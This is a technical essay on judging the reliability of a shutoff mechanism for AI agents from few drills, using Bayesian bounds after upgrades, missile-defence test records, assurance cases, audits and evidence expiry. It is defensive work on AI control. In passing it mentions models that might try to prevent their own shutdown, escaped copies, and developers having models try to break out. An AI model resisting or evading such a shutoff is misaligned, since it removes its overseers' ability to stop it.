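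The 53% is wrong because it leaves out the failure but counts the two passes before it. If the repair made a new version, only the two drills after the repair count; otherwise, all five do. The 66% is lower than the 78% because it uses more drills, but it assumes that the repair did no harm.

Engineers should stage the failed situation again after a repair, but a pass only shows that the repair works in that situation. The retest doesn't belong in the count, because nobody drew the situation at random. One retest is also weak evidence that an intermittent fault has gone. If the fault spoils one attempt in five, a useless repair would pass the retest 80% of the time, and it would take 14 passes in a row to rule out a useless repair at 95% confidence. It is usually cheaper to reproduce the fault on the affected stage alone, make the repair, and then show over many component tests that the fault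 has gone.

The developer should also report how many repairs it has made, because a run of passes after many failures and repairs may be luck.

### What an old record can lend to a new version

A nuclear plant that replaces its reactor shutdown system has much the same problem. The old system may have years of service behind it, while the new one has a few tests and a design that everyone believes is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how much that belief should add to confidence in the new system.

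Regulators already rely on the belief that a new system is at least as safe as an old one. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route to approval for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires that a change leave safety at least equivalent to its previous level. But Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has quantified this belief. They express it as c, the assessor's confidence that the new system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no higher than the old one's. They then apply conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the worst result over all the priors consistent with the assessor's beliefs.

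In their simplest scenario, the assessor knows the old pfd exactly. Call it a. With probability c, the new pfd is at most a, and in the worst case it equals a. With probability 1 − c, the new version is worse than the old one, and in the worst case it never works. Before any test of the new version, its expected pfd can therefore be as high as

c × a + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − a)c

If the old pfd is 1% and c is 90%, the result is 10.9%. Raising c to 99% lowers it to 2.0%. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse still gets 1%, because the new version may be only as good as the old one.

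Nobody knows the old pfd exactly, so in the second scenario the assessor is only, say, 90% confident that it is at most 1%. That leaves a 10% chance that the old version was worse than 1%. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the new version is worse than the old. In the worst case these never occur together, so their probabilities add up to 20%, and the assessor can be only 80% confident that the new pfd is at most 1%. The table applies this calculation to an upgrade of the example shutoff.

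| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Worst-case expected pfd before new tests | After 5 passes by the new version | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.4% | 7.6% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 20.8% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 99% | 11.9% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 100% | 10.9% | 1.7% | 1.2% |

Five new drills offset much of the doubt about the upgrade, but no number of passes can bring the result below 1%. Doubts also accumulate over a series of upgrades. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence and is 95% sure of each of four upgrades, her confidence in the 1% falls to 70%. Five passes by the latest version would then leave a worst-case expected pfd of 3.4%, twice the 1.7% for an unchanged shutoff.

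The third scenario adds a belief that the old version may have had no relevant fault. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old pfd is at most 0.1% and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. After the new version passes 1,000 tests, the worst-case expected pfd is 0.104%. If the assessor also gives the old version a 50% chance of being faultless, there is at least a 40% chance that both versions are faultless, and the worst-case figure falls to 0.036%. It keeps falling towards zero with more passes. After ten passes, the extra belief lowers the figure only from 0.51% to 0.47%, so adding it would be little help to a developer with five drills.

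In the fourth scenario, the assessor has enough data on the old version to justify a complete distribution for its pfd, but this helps less than one might expect. If the distribution averages 0.1% and the assessor is 90% confident that the new version is no worse than the old, the worst-case figure is 0.067% after 1,000 passes. It can never fall below about 0.01%, because the worst case assigns the 10% chance that the upgrade did harm to the lowest values of the old version's pfd. Adding a 50% chance that the old version was faultless removes this limit and cuts the figure after 1,000 passes to 0.025%.

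### Where the confidence could come from

All these results depend on c, and Littlewood and colleagues admit that estimating it takes a lot of work. For a bug fix, they suggest 50% as a cautious value, because programmers who try to remove a fault succeed more often than they make things worse. The first row of the table shows that a c of 50% supports little before the new version has passed some drills.

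An upgrade that only adds a check, such as a second alarm that can also trigger the shutoff, deserves much more confidence. It could still cause harm, because the new alarm might flood the approver with messages. Replacing a part with a more reliable one can also backfire if the part's specification is wrong about what the rest of the system needs, because the new part may follow that specification more closely than the old one did.

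The same mathematics applies to an unchanged mechanism in a new environment if c is the confidence that the new environment is no more demanding than the old one. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which measures the rocket's motion, in Ariane 5, whose first flight failed in 1996. Littlewood and colleagues cite this reuse as a well-known case in which that confidence was misplaced. For a shutoff, the new environment is usually a new model. A high c would be hard to justify for a more capable model that starts more agents and has wider permissions, because each of those differences makes the model harder to shut off.

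### Why the old version's distribution is an optimistic prior

An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one might use her distribution for the old version's pfd as the prior for the new version's, then update it with the new drills. This looks cautious because the prior should be too pessimistic if the new version is better.

If a new version is certainly no worse than the old one, an assessor might judge it by reusing their beliefs about the old version's probability of failure on demand (pfd). Littlewood and colleagues prove that this is conservative before any drills but can be too optimistic after a run of passes. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the old shutoff had a pfd of 1% and a 10% chance that it had a pfd of 50%. Perhaps the upgrade did nothing for a good shutoff but reduced a bad one's pfd from 50% to 18%. A run of passes is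 stronger evidence against a pfd of 50% than against one of 18%, so an assessor who reuses the old beliefs can become too confident that the new shutoff is good.

| Prior for the new version | Expected pfd before any test | After 5 passes |
|---|---|---|
| The old distribution (1% or 50%) | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| A version that is certainly no worse (1% or 18%) | 2.7% | 1.7% |

The upgrade reduced the shutoff's worst-case failure rate from 50% to 18%, but it also made the worst case harder to detect with drills. A shutoff that fails half the time passes five drills only 3% of the time, so five passes practically rule it out. One that fails 18% of the time passes all five 37% of the time, so five passes leave much more doubt.

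The shortcut's error depends on the distribution and the number of tests. Suppose the assessor started from a uniform prior and the old shutoff passed five drills. If the new version is certainly no worse and also passes five drills, the shortcut gives an expected pfd of 8.3%, and the worst case is 8.6%. If the new version passes sixty, the figures are 1.5% and 2.4%. With only a handful of drills, the assessor has more reason to worry about the assumption that the upgrade certainly did no harm than about the shortcut's error.

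### Families of versions and growth curves

Both of the usual alternatives use the whole series of versions instead of a single pair.

A *hierarchical model* treats the pfds of the versions as draws from a common distribution, which describes how good this team's shutoffs tend to be. The analyst puts a prior on that distribution and updates it with the test results from every version. The estimate for each version then lies between the failure rate in its own tests and the average across versions. Analysts have used such models in the nuclear industry.

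The model assumes that the versions are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing any results, the analyst has no reason to expect one to be better than another. This is an odd assumption for a series of upgrades, each meant to improve on the last. Littlewood and colleagues add that the analyst needs a prior over every possible shape of the common distribution, which is even harder to justify than a prior for one pfd. They also say that different software systems are seldom similar enough for the model to apply.

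It also needs several tests of at least some of the versions. Suppose the five drills tested five different versions once each. If the average pfd in the family is m, each version passes its one drill with probability 1 − m, whether the versions are nearly identical or very different. The five passes therefore limit m to at most 45% but give no information about how much the versions vary. The developer could claim that the shutoffs it builds fail on no more than 45% of demands on average, but the one in service now could still be much worse than average.

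A *reliability-growth model* assumes that repairs tend to make a system more reliable. Engineers run the system until it fails, repair the fault and run it again, then fit a curve to the intervals between failures. The simplest kind of model assumes that every fault is equally likely to cause a failure and that every repair removes one fault and adds none. Littlewood and Verrall's 1973 model is more realistic because it assumes only that each repair probably lowers the failure rate.

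Fitting these models requires data on failures, preferably dozens of them, so a developer with five passes and no failures cannot fit one. The models also describe how reliability changes as faults are repaired, so the curve no longer applies if a new feature or a new AI model introduces faults that no earlier version had.

Even a smooth growth curve isn't enough to support a claim about the current version. Most of the data come from earlier versions, and the estimate for the latest one assumes that its last change went as well as previous changes did on average. If that change made the mechanism less reliable, the curve will show it only after failures have happened. A growth trend gives some confidence that the new version is no worse, but that version still has to pass its own tests.

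### Missile defence: twenty tests of four kill vehicles

The American system for intercepting long-range missiles, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has had few full tests, many design changes and close outside scrutiny. A rocket carries a *kill vehicle* into space, where it separates, steers towards the incoming warhead and destroys it by collision. *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (Lewis and Grego, 2021) lists 19 intercept tests from October 1999 to March 2019. The tests with a listed price cost between $210 million and $360 million each. The twentieth test, in December 2023, succeeded, and according to the contractor Northrop Grumman it was the programme's last scheduled flight test.

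The table groups the tests by kill vehicle, with exact two-sided 95% intervals. CE stands for Capability Enhancement.

| Kill vehicle | Tests | Failures | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 1999–2005 | 10 | 5 | 19% to 81% |
| CE-I, 2006–2013 | 4 | 1 | 1% to 81% |
| CE-II, 2010–2014 | 3 | 2 | 9% to 99% |
| CE-II Block 1, 2017–2023 | 3 | 0 | 0% to 71% |
| All except prototypes | 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
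| All | 20 | 8 | 19% to 64% |

The newest kill vehicle has never missed, yet its record is compatible with a failure rate of 71%. The pooled interval is narrower but describes a mixture of designs, half of them prototypes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight*, appendix 7 (2016), points out that the prototype tests used surrogate components and could not use the radars that would guide a real interception, because of where the rockets were launched.

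Block 1 may well be better than its predecessors, but its three successes could also be due to chance. If the eight failures had fallen at random among the twenty tests, all three Block 1 tests would have succeeded 19% of the time.

The earlier kill vehicles failed in 8 of 17 tests, or 47%. Suppose an assessor takes that as their true failure rate and is 90% sure that Block 1 is no worse. The worst-case expected failure rate for Block 1 is then 52% before its first flight and about 48% after three hits, and further hits could never bring it below 47%. Believing that an upgrade did no harm is of little use when the old version was unreliable. Likewise, the developer of a shutoff that has failed several drills will do better by restarting the count of drills with the new version.

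In a simple hierarchical model, the analyst takes the family's average failure rate of 40% and decides how many tests of Block 1 it should count as. If it counts as two tests, the estimated failure rate for Block 1 is 16%. If it counts as ten, the estimate is 31%, and if all the kill vehicles share one failure rate, the estimate is 40%. The data give little basis for choosing among these options, because with the average held at 40%, the twenty results are only about three times as probable under a single shared failure rate as under the two-test weighting.

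Growth models do no better. One common form assumes that the expected number of failures in the first n tests is A × n^b, where b below 1 means that the system is improving. For these twenty tests, b is close to 1, so there is no overall sign of improvement. The order of the results gives even more reason to distrust a trend, including the current run of four successes. By October 2002 the programme had four successes in a row, and the next three tests failed. By December 2008 it had three more successes in a row, and again the next three tests failed, starting with the first two intercept tests of the new CE-II.

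Repairs have a mixed record too. The CE-II's guidance failed in January 2010 and again that December, but the next CE-II intercept test, in June 2014, succeeded. Kill vehicles failed to separate from their rockets in 2000, 2002 and 2013. The causes may have differed each time, but engineers who had solved the problem once could not assume it would stay solved in later designs.

### How to get a better percentage from the same tests

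Sources disagree on how many of the twenty tests succeeded. The September 2006 test produced only a glancing blow. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, counts it as a success, but the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judged it "a hit but not a kill", according to the blog Mostly Missile Defense (2013). Grego (2014), in *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, therefore counted 8 successes in 17 tests when the agency counted 9.

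In March 2019 the Missile Defense Agency fired two interceptors at one target. The first hit the warhead, and the second hit another object. DOT&E's *FY19 Ballistic Missile Defense Systems* confirms that the second did what the firing plan required. The agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2018) listed 10 intercepts in 18 attempts. By 2021, with only this test added, the agency reported 12 in 19. It had apparently counted the test as two intercepts but one attempt, a method that would give a success rate of 200% if every test were a double launch and every interceptor hit.

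Counting tests gives 11 successes in 19. Counting interceptors gives 11 in 20 if the analyst rejects either the glancing blow or the hit on the other object. The 95% interval for the failure rate is then 23% to 68%. The various counts put the success rate between 50% and 63%, so the choice of count matters much less than the width of the interval.

The choice of start date and of which systems to count affects the success rate more. Defense News' *Direct collision for US homeland missile defense interceptor test against ICBM target*, from May 2017, gives 10 successes in 18 tests since 1999, 5 in 10 since 2002 and 2 in 5 since 2008. The last figure omits a success in December 2008, which would make it 3 in 6. The Missile Defense Agency's 2018 fact sheet opens with 86 successes in 105 attempts, or 82%, but that total includes Patriot and other systems that use different interceptors, mostly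 against shorter-range missiles.

The most defensible way to raise the percentage is to count only the tests that reached the *endgame*, in which the kill vehicle is flying free and has to find and hit its target. Five of the eight failures happened earlier. The interceptor never left its silo in two of them, and the kill vehicle failed to separate in the other three. Of the remaining 15 tests, 12 (80%) succeeded, which gives a failure rate of 20%, with an interval of 4% to 48%.

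An engineer who designs sensors for the kill vehicle needs this figure. But defending a city also requires the interceptor to leave the silo, so the failure rate for the whole system still has to include the other five tests. Similarly, a developer testing a shutoff could count only the drills in which the stop command arrived. The developer can report that failure rate as evidence about the last two stages, provided that it also reports the rate across all drills.

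### What the official reviewers concluded

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has watched these tests for two decades and does not publish a failure rate. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its report for fiscal year 2025, concludes that the system has demonstrated the capability to defend the United States against a small number of long-range missiles with simple countermeasures when all the supporting sensors are available. The 2019 report reached almost the same conclusion.

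A demonstrated capability is a much weaker claim than a reliability figure. DOT&E adds that nobody can fully assess the overall missile-defence system's effectiveness without an end-to-end simulation, which the agency stopped funding in fiscal 2024. The previous year's edition of DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* had found the existing simulations inadequate for operational assessments. The agency also tends to design flight tests to demonstrate one new capability rather than to resemble a real attack. The tests are therefore not a random draw from the demand profile, and even the wide intervals in the table understate the uncertainty.

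The December 2023 test, for example, counts as a third success for Block 1, but it is also only one test of a new mode of operation. According to the U.S. Army's *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test*, it was the first test in which a three-stage interceptor flew with its third stage switched off, so that it could release the kill vehicle earlier.

Some changes have never had an intercept test. According to DOT&E, the agency put new software into the CE-I kill vehicles in July 2019 to improve how they track targets and tell them apart. The last intercept test of a CE-I was in July 2013, and it failed. Ground tests may give good reasons to trust the new software, but all the CE-I intercept tests took place before it was installed.

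The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has focused on test planning. In 2014 it reviewed a Defense Department report that was supposed to explain the options if planned tests did not show that the repair after the December 2010 failure had worked. The GAO found that the report offered limited insight into those options (Defense Daily, *GAO Finds DoD Report Offers Limited Insight Into GMD Testing Options*). In 2020 it found that the Missile Defense Agency had conducted only 37% of its tests on schedule over the previous decade, and it recommended an independent assessment of the agency's test planning (Defense Daily, *GAO*, 2020).

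The next upgrade will be the largest so far. The Pentagon cancelled one replacement for the kill vehicle in 2019 and is now developing a new rocket and kill vehicle, the Next Generation Interceptor. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) warns that the simulations used to test it don't fully represent how it will operate. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the interceptor was still awaiting its design review, after an 18-month delay over motor problems. It will have no flight record when it first flies. The twenty earlier tests will be evidence about the radars, the command network and the crews, to the extent that those stay the same.

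### Deciding which tests to repeat

The developer of a shutoff can prepare better, because most of its tests are easy to repeat. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer a template for arguing that an autonomous system is still safe after a change. The developer argues that the planned changes are adequate, that it has implemented and deployed them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is sound. The procedure below supplies the tests that support the second claim.

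An engineer first compares the new version with the version list in the claim and writes down every difference, including those in the AI models, the workload and the staff. The engineer then asks, for each stage and each handover between stages, whether any of these differences could change the result of a test. Someone who did not make the change should check the answers, since its author is likely to think it affects very little.

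Evidence carries over only where the answer is no. The table gives a reasonable starting point for the example shutoff.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Evidence that carries over |
|---|---|---|
| New duty roster | Component tests of authorisation, at random hours | Component tests of the other four stages |
| Rewritten command software | Sixty component tests and an overload test of sending, then the complete procedure on a few spare machines | Component tests of the other four stages |
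| New AI model | Component tests of detection, cutting and confirmation, then a drill with all the agents working together | Component tests of authorisation and sending |
| Repair after a failed drill | The failed situation, then the same tests as for any other change to that stage | Component tests of the stages that the repair did not touch |

Component tests are quick to replace. Rewriting the command software leaves the sending stage with no valid tests, so the component tests together give no useful bound on the failure probability until that stage is retested. Sixty tests of the stage without a failure restore the developer's earlier bound of 4.9%, which excludes interface failures.

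Full tests are harder to replace, but after any change in the table, the developer should run at least one, drawn at random, before relying on the new version. A single pass is only weak evidence that the pfd is low, but the test can expose a gross interface failure, such as an alarm and a command system that no longer use the same names. To decide whether one test is enough, the assessor states her confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, gives her reasons, and calculates the worst-case expected pfd. If the result is too high for the claim, the developer needs more full tests or an upgrade that is easier to defend.

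Small changes need their own limit, because a developer could make forty of them and call each one harmless. The assessor can keep a running total of the doubt each change adds, as in the example of four upgrades at 95% each, and require a new series of full tests when the total passes a limit she set in advance. For the example shutoff, she might set the limit at 20 percentage points, which four such upgrades would use up.

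The developer should publish both the number of passes since the last change and the number across all versions. If the rewrite of the command software came after the third drill, the developer should report two passes since the rewrite, with a bound of 78%, and five passes across all versions, with a bound of 45%, along with the reasons for believing that the rewrite did no harm.

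## Reaching a verdict and reporting it

The developer now has several figures for the same shutoff. The full tests alone give an upper bound of 45% on the pfd. A limit on interface failures lowers this bound to 8.9%, and an assessor with a strong prior belief can calculate a worst-case average of 1.7%. Each figure is correct under its own assumptions, so a board that sees only one of them may make the wrong decision.

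### A statement for the example shutoff

"The shutoff has been tested and works" is true of the example. But a developer whose shutoff fails on one demand in five could write the same sentence after five lucky drills. A more useful statement would look like this:

> When a model running in our data centres takes an action on our list of prohibited actions, the shutoff will stop every copy of it, close its outside connections and cancel its pending instructions. Staff will confirm this within 60 minutes of the action. This statement applies to the attached list of versions and to demands in the attached proportions. We began five full tests of these versions, with situations and times drawn at random. We abandoned none of the tests, and the shutoff passed all five. It also passed sixty component tests of each stage. The table gives the highest probability of failure on demand consistent with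 these results at 95% confidence. We have no evidence about copies on other people's machines, a model that tries to prevent its own shutdown, or workloads above the heaviest we have tested. This statement lapses at the end of February, before the command system's security certificate expires, or sooner if we change the models, their permissions, the command software or the people who can authorise a stop.

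| Upper bound on the pfd | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| 45% | The five drills were independent and resembled real demands |
| 8.9% | The same, the component tests also resembled real demands, and interface failures affect at most 5% of demands |
| 4.5% | The same, but with no interface failures at all |
| 71% | The drills resembled real demands but were correlated at 0.5, for example because the same staff ran them all |

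The 45% comes first because it needs the fewest assumptions. The developer should use the 8.9% only if it can defend the 5% limit, and should name the person who set that limit. The 1.7% does not belong in this table because it is an average and the table lists upper bounds. It can go on a separate line, next to the belief it depends on (90% confidence, before the drills, that the pfd was at most 1%).

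Published claims about real shutoffs are becoming more specific. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI has a mechanism that stops the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction. A test could contradict this claim because the claim gives a time limit and a starting point. But the 35 seconds don't include detection and authorisation. In the example shutoff, sending the command and cutting off the machines take only about 7 of the 38 minutes. A regulator would also need to know how many times OpenAI had tried the mechanism, and under what load.

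### From a failure rate to a decision

Whether a pfd is low enough depends on how often the developer needs the shutoff and how much harm a failure does:

expected yearly loss = demands per year × pfd × average loss when the shutoff fails

*R-BED* uses a similar formula, with a separate factor for the chance that other controls contain the failure. The loss has to be the average over failures, which may be much higher than the average over all demands. Suppose nine incidents in ten would cost $100 million if nobody stopped them, and the tenth would cost $1.1 billion. The average over all incidents is $200 million, but if the shutoff fails only in the largest ones, the average over failures is $1.1 billion.

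If the developer needs the shutoff once every two years and each failure costs $200 million, every percentage point of pfd adds $1 million a year to the expected loss. The earlier Bayesian calculation with an interface term gave an average pfd of 16%, so the expected loss is about $15.6 million a year. Almost all of it comes from possible interface failures, because after the component tests the stages themselves have an average pfd of only 1.5%.

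The developer could spend $3 million a year on the interfaces and repair half of these failures. It could pay $10 million a year for a second mechanism that works on 80% of the demands that defeat the first. Or it could take away some of the agents' permissions, which would halve the number of demands but lose $5 million a year in sales. The table shows the cost of each option plus the remaining expected loss, in millions of dollars a year.

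| Option | Now | If a sixth drill passes | If a sixth drill fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 15.6 | 13.8 | 25.2 |
| Repair half of the interface failures | 11.5 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| Add a second mechanism | 13.1 | 12.8 | 15.0 |
| Halve the demands | 12.8 | 11.9 | 17.6 |

Work on the interfaces is the cheapest option now and would remain so if the sixth drill succeeded. If the drill failed, the second mechanism would be cheaper by about $1.4 million. A failure has a 16% chance, so the drill is worth about $0.2 million for this decision, and the developer should run it only if it costs less than that. That figure somewhat undervalues the drill, because a failure would also reveal a fault to repair.

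If each failure cost $1 billion, the second mechanism would be the cheapest option in all three columns. A sixth drill then could not change the decision, so the developer should build the second mechanism without waiting for the drill. In the original case, reducing demands would be the best choice if the lost permissions cost less than about $3.7 million a year, perhaps because few customers used them.

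The decision also depends heavily on the pfd used in the formula. An assessor who accepts the 1.7% would expect to lose $1.7 million a year, less than the cost of any improvement, and would change nothing. A regulator who uses the 45% bound would calculate a loss of $45 million a year and require the second mechanism. The regulator's figure overstates the expected loss because 45% is a ceiling, but the assessor's figure depends on a belief that can hardly be checked with five drills.

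An average can also look acceptable when a single failure would be ruinous. *R-BED* therefore requires a separate *stressed loss*, the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, with no probability attached. It also leaves deaths and other harms that have no price out of the sum. The board can judge those by the failure rate itself, which here is one failure every 13 years on average, and has to decide whether the people at risk should have to accept that rate.

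### When the developer cannot show the required level

Suppose a regulator requires a pfd of at most 10%, shown by full tests alone. The developer needs 29 clean drills and has five. At five drills a year, the remaining 24 will take almost five years. Until then, the developer can restrict what the AI system does, add a safeguard, or ask someone with the authority to accept the risk.

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its training by keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Many other jobs stayed paused until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.

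A restriction should block the route to the harm. Offering a model to only 5% of customers reduces the number of ordinary mistakes, but one escaped copy could do as much damage as before. For a serious harm, *R-BED* therefore requires a control outside the model that prevents the harm, with evidence that the control works, and does not accept a percentage limit. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such a restriction. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

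An added safeguard needs evidence of its own. *R-BED* has a four-step scale for controls: present, properly designed, effective in tests, and independently verified. To reach the third step, a control must have a measured failure rate whose upper bound is below a limit the developer set before testing. With a limit of 10%, the example shutoff would remain on the second step despite its five passes, and an untested backup would be no higher.

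The third choice is to accept the risk openly. A named person signs a statement that the required reliability has not been shown, gives the reasons for going ahead and sets an end date. A board can reasonably accept a risk to its own company's money, but it has a much weaker claim to accept one for people outside the company, which is a reason to give that decision to a regulator.

### The assurance case and its numbers

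The statement summarizes a full argument called an *assurance case*, or a *safety case* when it concerns safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three parts. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence consists of facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

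For the example shutoff, the main claim might be that the pfd is at most 8.9%. It rests on five smaller claims:

- The drills resembled real demands.
- The component tests did too.
- Interface failures affect at most 5% of demands.
- The records are complete.
- Nothing on the version list has changed.

A reviewer can challenge each of these separately, for example by objecting that the same manager authorised all five stops. Bloomfield and Rushby call a specific doubt like this a *defeater*. Under their method, *Assurance 2.0*, the developer should look for defeaters and answer them.

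Specialists disagree about whether to go further and calculate a probability that the whole argument is right. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. One method multiplies the confidence in each component, and the other adds up the doubts. By either method, 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in every component. The researchers doubt that anyone could be that confident in claims about the future, and they expect a complete case to be harder still. An argument with several independent lines of support might allow higher confidence.

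The five claims about the shutoff have the same problem. If the assessor is 95% sure of each and they are independent, she is only 77% sure that all five are true. The 95% confidence level reported with the 8.9% figure doesn't include this doubt, because it is calculated on the assumption that all five are true.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, are more optimistic about quantifying confidence. They use *subjective logic*, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r favourable results and s unfavourable ones, belief is r / (r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2). The five drills give 71% belief that the shutoff will work on a demand, no disbelief and 29% uncertainty. The analyst then uses rules for combining opinions to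 carry these figures up through the argument, and must also state how strongly each step supports the next.

This shows ignorance more clearly than a single percentage does. But to turn the opinion into a probability, the analyst has to divide up the uncertainty using a *base rate*, which works like a prior. A base rate of 50% gives an 86% chance that the shutoff will work, while a base rate of 90% gives 97%, and the analyst can't tell from the five drills which base rate is right.

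Barrett, Fox and colleagues also had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities, to make such judgements easier for outsiders to reproduce, although reproducible estimates can still be wrong. The group concluded that credible numbers are very hard to get but that trying to produce them improves the safety case. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, likewise lists quantitative risk assessment for AI as an important open problem.

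For a shutoff, it is sensible to calculate numbers where there are trials to count and to list the remaining judgements beside them. Knowing that the claim about interfaces is the weakest would be more useful to a board than an overall figure of 77%, because the board can pay for work on interfaces.

The board also has to understand the case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that safety cases once showed that their writers understood the system, but that time pressure and AI-written documents have weakened this link. They propose that decision-makers demonstrate their understanding by explaining the argument, reasoning from it, making predictions with it, challenging it and revising it. They have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on decision-makers. A director who understands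 the example statement should be able to say that if one of the five drills turns out to have used an older version, four passes remain and the bound rises to 53%.

OpenAI has proposed safety cases for training as well as for release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover a model's use inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

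According to 卜's Chinese press report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI has a different member of staff write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody finds a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start its plan for pausing all affected runs. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

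A dissenting report and a veto make it harder to ignore a weak argument, but they do not determine how much testing is enough. The guidelines also rely on an automatic shutoff that is supposed to pause a training run if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Eight days before OpenAI published the guidelines, its automatic kill switch failed on a training run. A safety case for training should therefore include a statement about the shutoff like the one above.

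### What an outside verifier needs to see

The reviewers with a veto work for the company that wants to continue the run, so outsiders have good reason to want a separate check. California's proposals also call for one. How useful that check is depends on what the verifier can see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, with auditors taking less on trust at each higher level. They regard level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers. At level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors can be more confident because they see more non-public information and assess the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

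A verifier who receives only the developer's summary of five passes can check the arithmetic but cannot know whether the developer abandoned a sixth drill. To check more than the arithmetic, the verifier needs the following.

| What the verifier needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The claim, scoring rules and test plan, with proof of their dates | Rules that the developer chose after seeing the results |
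| Machine and network records for the whole year | Abandoned drills, and real demands that nobody counted |
| The change log | Drills that tested a different version |
| Private interviews with duty staff | Warnings before a drill, and help outside the procedure |
| The right to choose the date and situation of at least one full test | A shutoff that works only when staff are ready for it |

Some of these records contain trade secrets or would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want auditors to choose their own criteria, disclose financial ties to the company and wait before taking a job there.

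Even with all this access, the verifier has only five full tests to examine, so an honest audit can confirm the 45% figure but can't lower it.

### When evidence should expire

An audit can go out of date within days if the system changes. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when an important condition stops being true. *R-BED* has a more detailed scheme, in which each piece of evidence gets a review date and a list of the parts of the system it depends on, each rated as critical, relevant or peripheral. The response to a change depends on this rating and on the size of the change.

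| Dependency | Small patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

Evidence marked for retesting can support existing use until a deadline, but the developer cannot rely on it to extend that use. The example shutoff's full tests depend on every part of the system, so almost any major change would invalidate them.

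None of these methods has a track record. The levels that Brundage and colleagues describe are a proposal, and *R-BED*, by a single independent researcher, states that nobody has validated its methods empirically. Its table is only an illustrative default. *R-BED* also does not add up the effect of many small patches, so a developer using it would need a separate limit, like the running total of doubt described earlier.

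The scheme works only if someone notices the change. Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations use a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. Such an organisation's statement could lapse without anyone there knowing. Its contract with that company should require notice of every update, and its software should check the model's version automatically.

A fixed expiry date helps with changes that nobody recorded, such as gradual staff turnover, but it can leave too few valid drills when full tests are scarce. If every drill expires after twelve months and the developer runs five a year, it will never have more than five valid drills, so the bound can't fall below 45%. With a limit of 24 months, it could reach ten drills and a bound of 26%. It is better to require a review on a fixed date, and to discard a drill only if the review finds a relevant change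 or can't rule one out.

The developer should keep the shutoff in service after its statement lapses, because a lapse does not mean that the shutoff has stopped working. But if the board gave agents a permission, such as making payments, because the shutoff had a current statement, the agents should lose that permission on the day the statement lapses and get it back when the developer has repeated the necessary tests.
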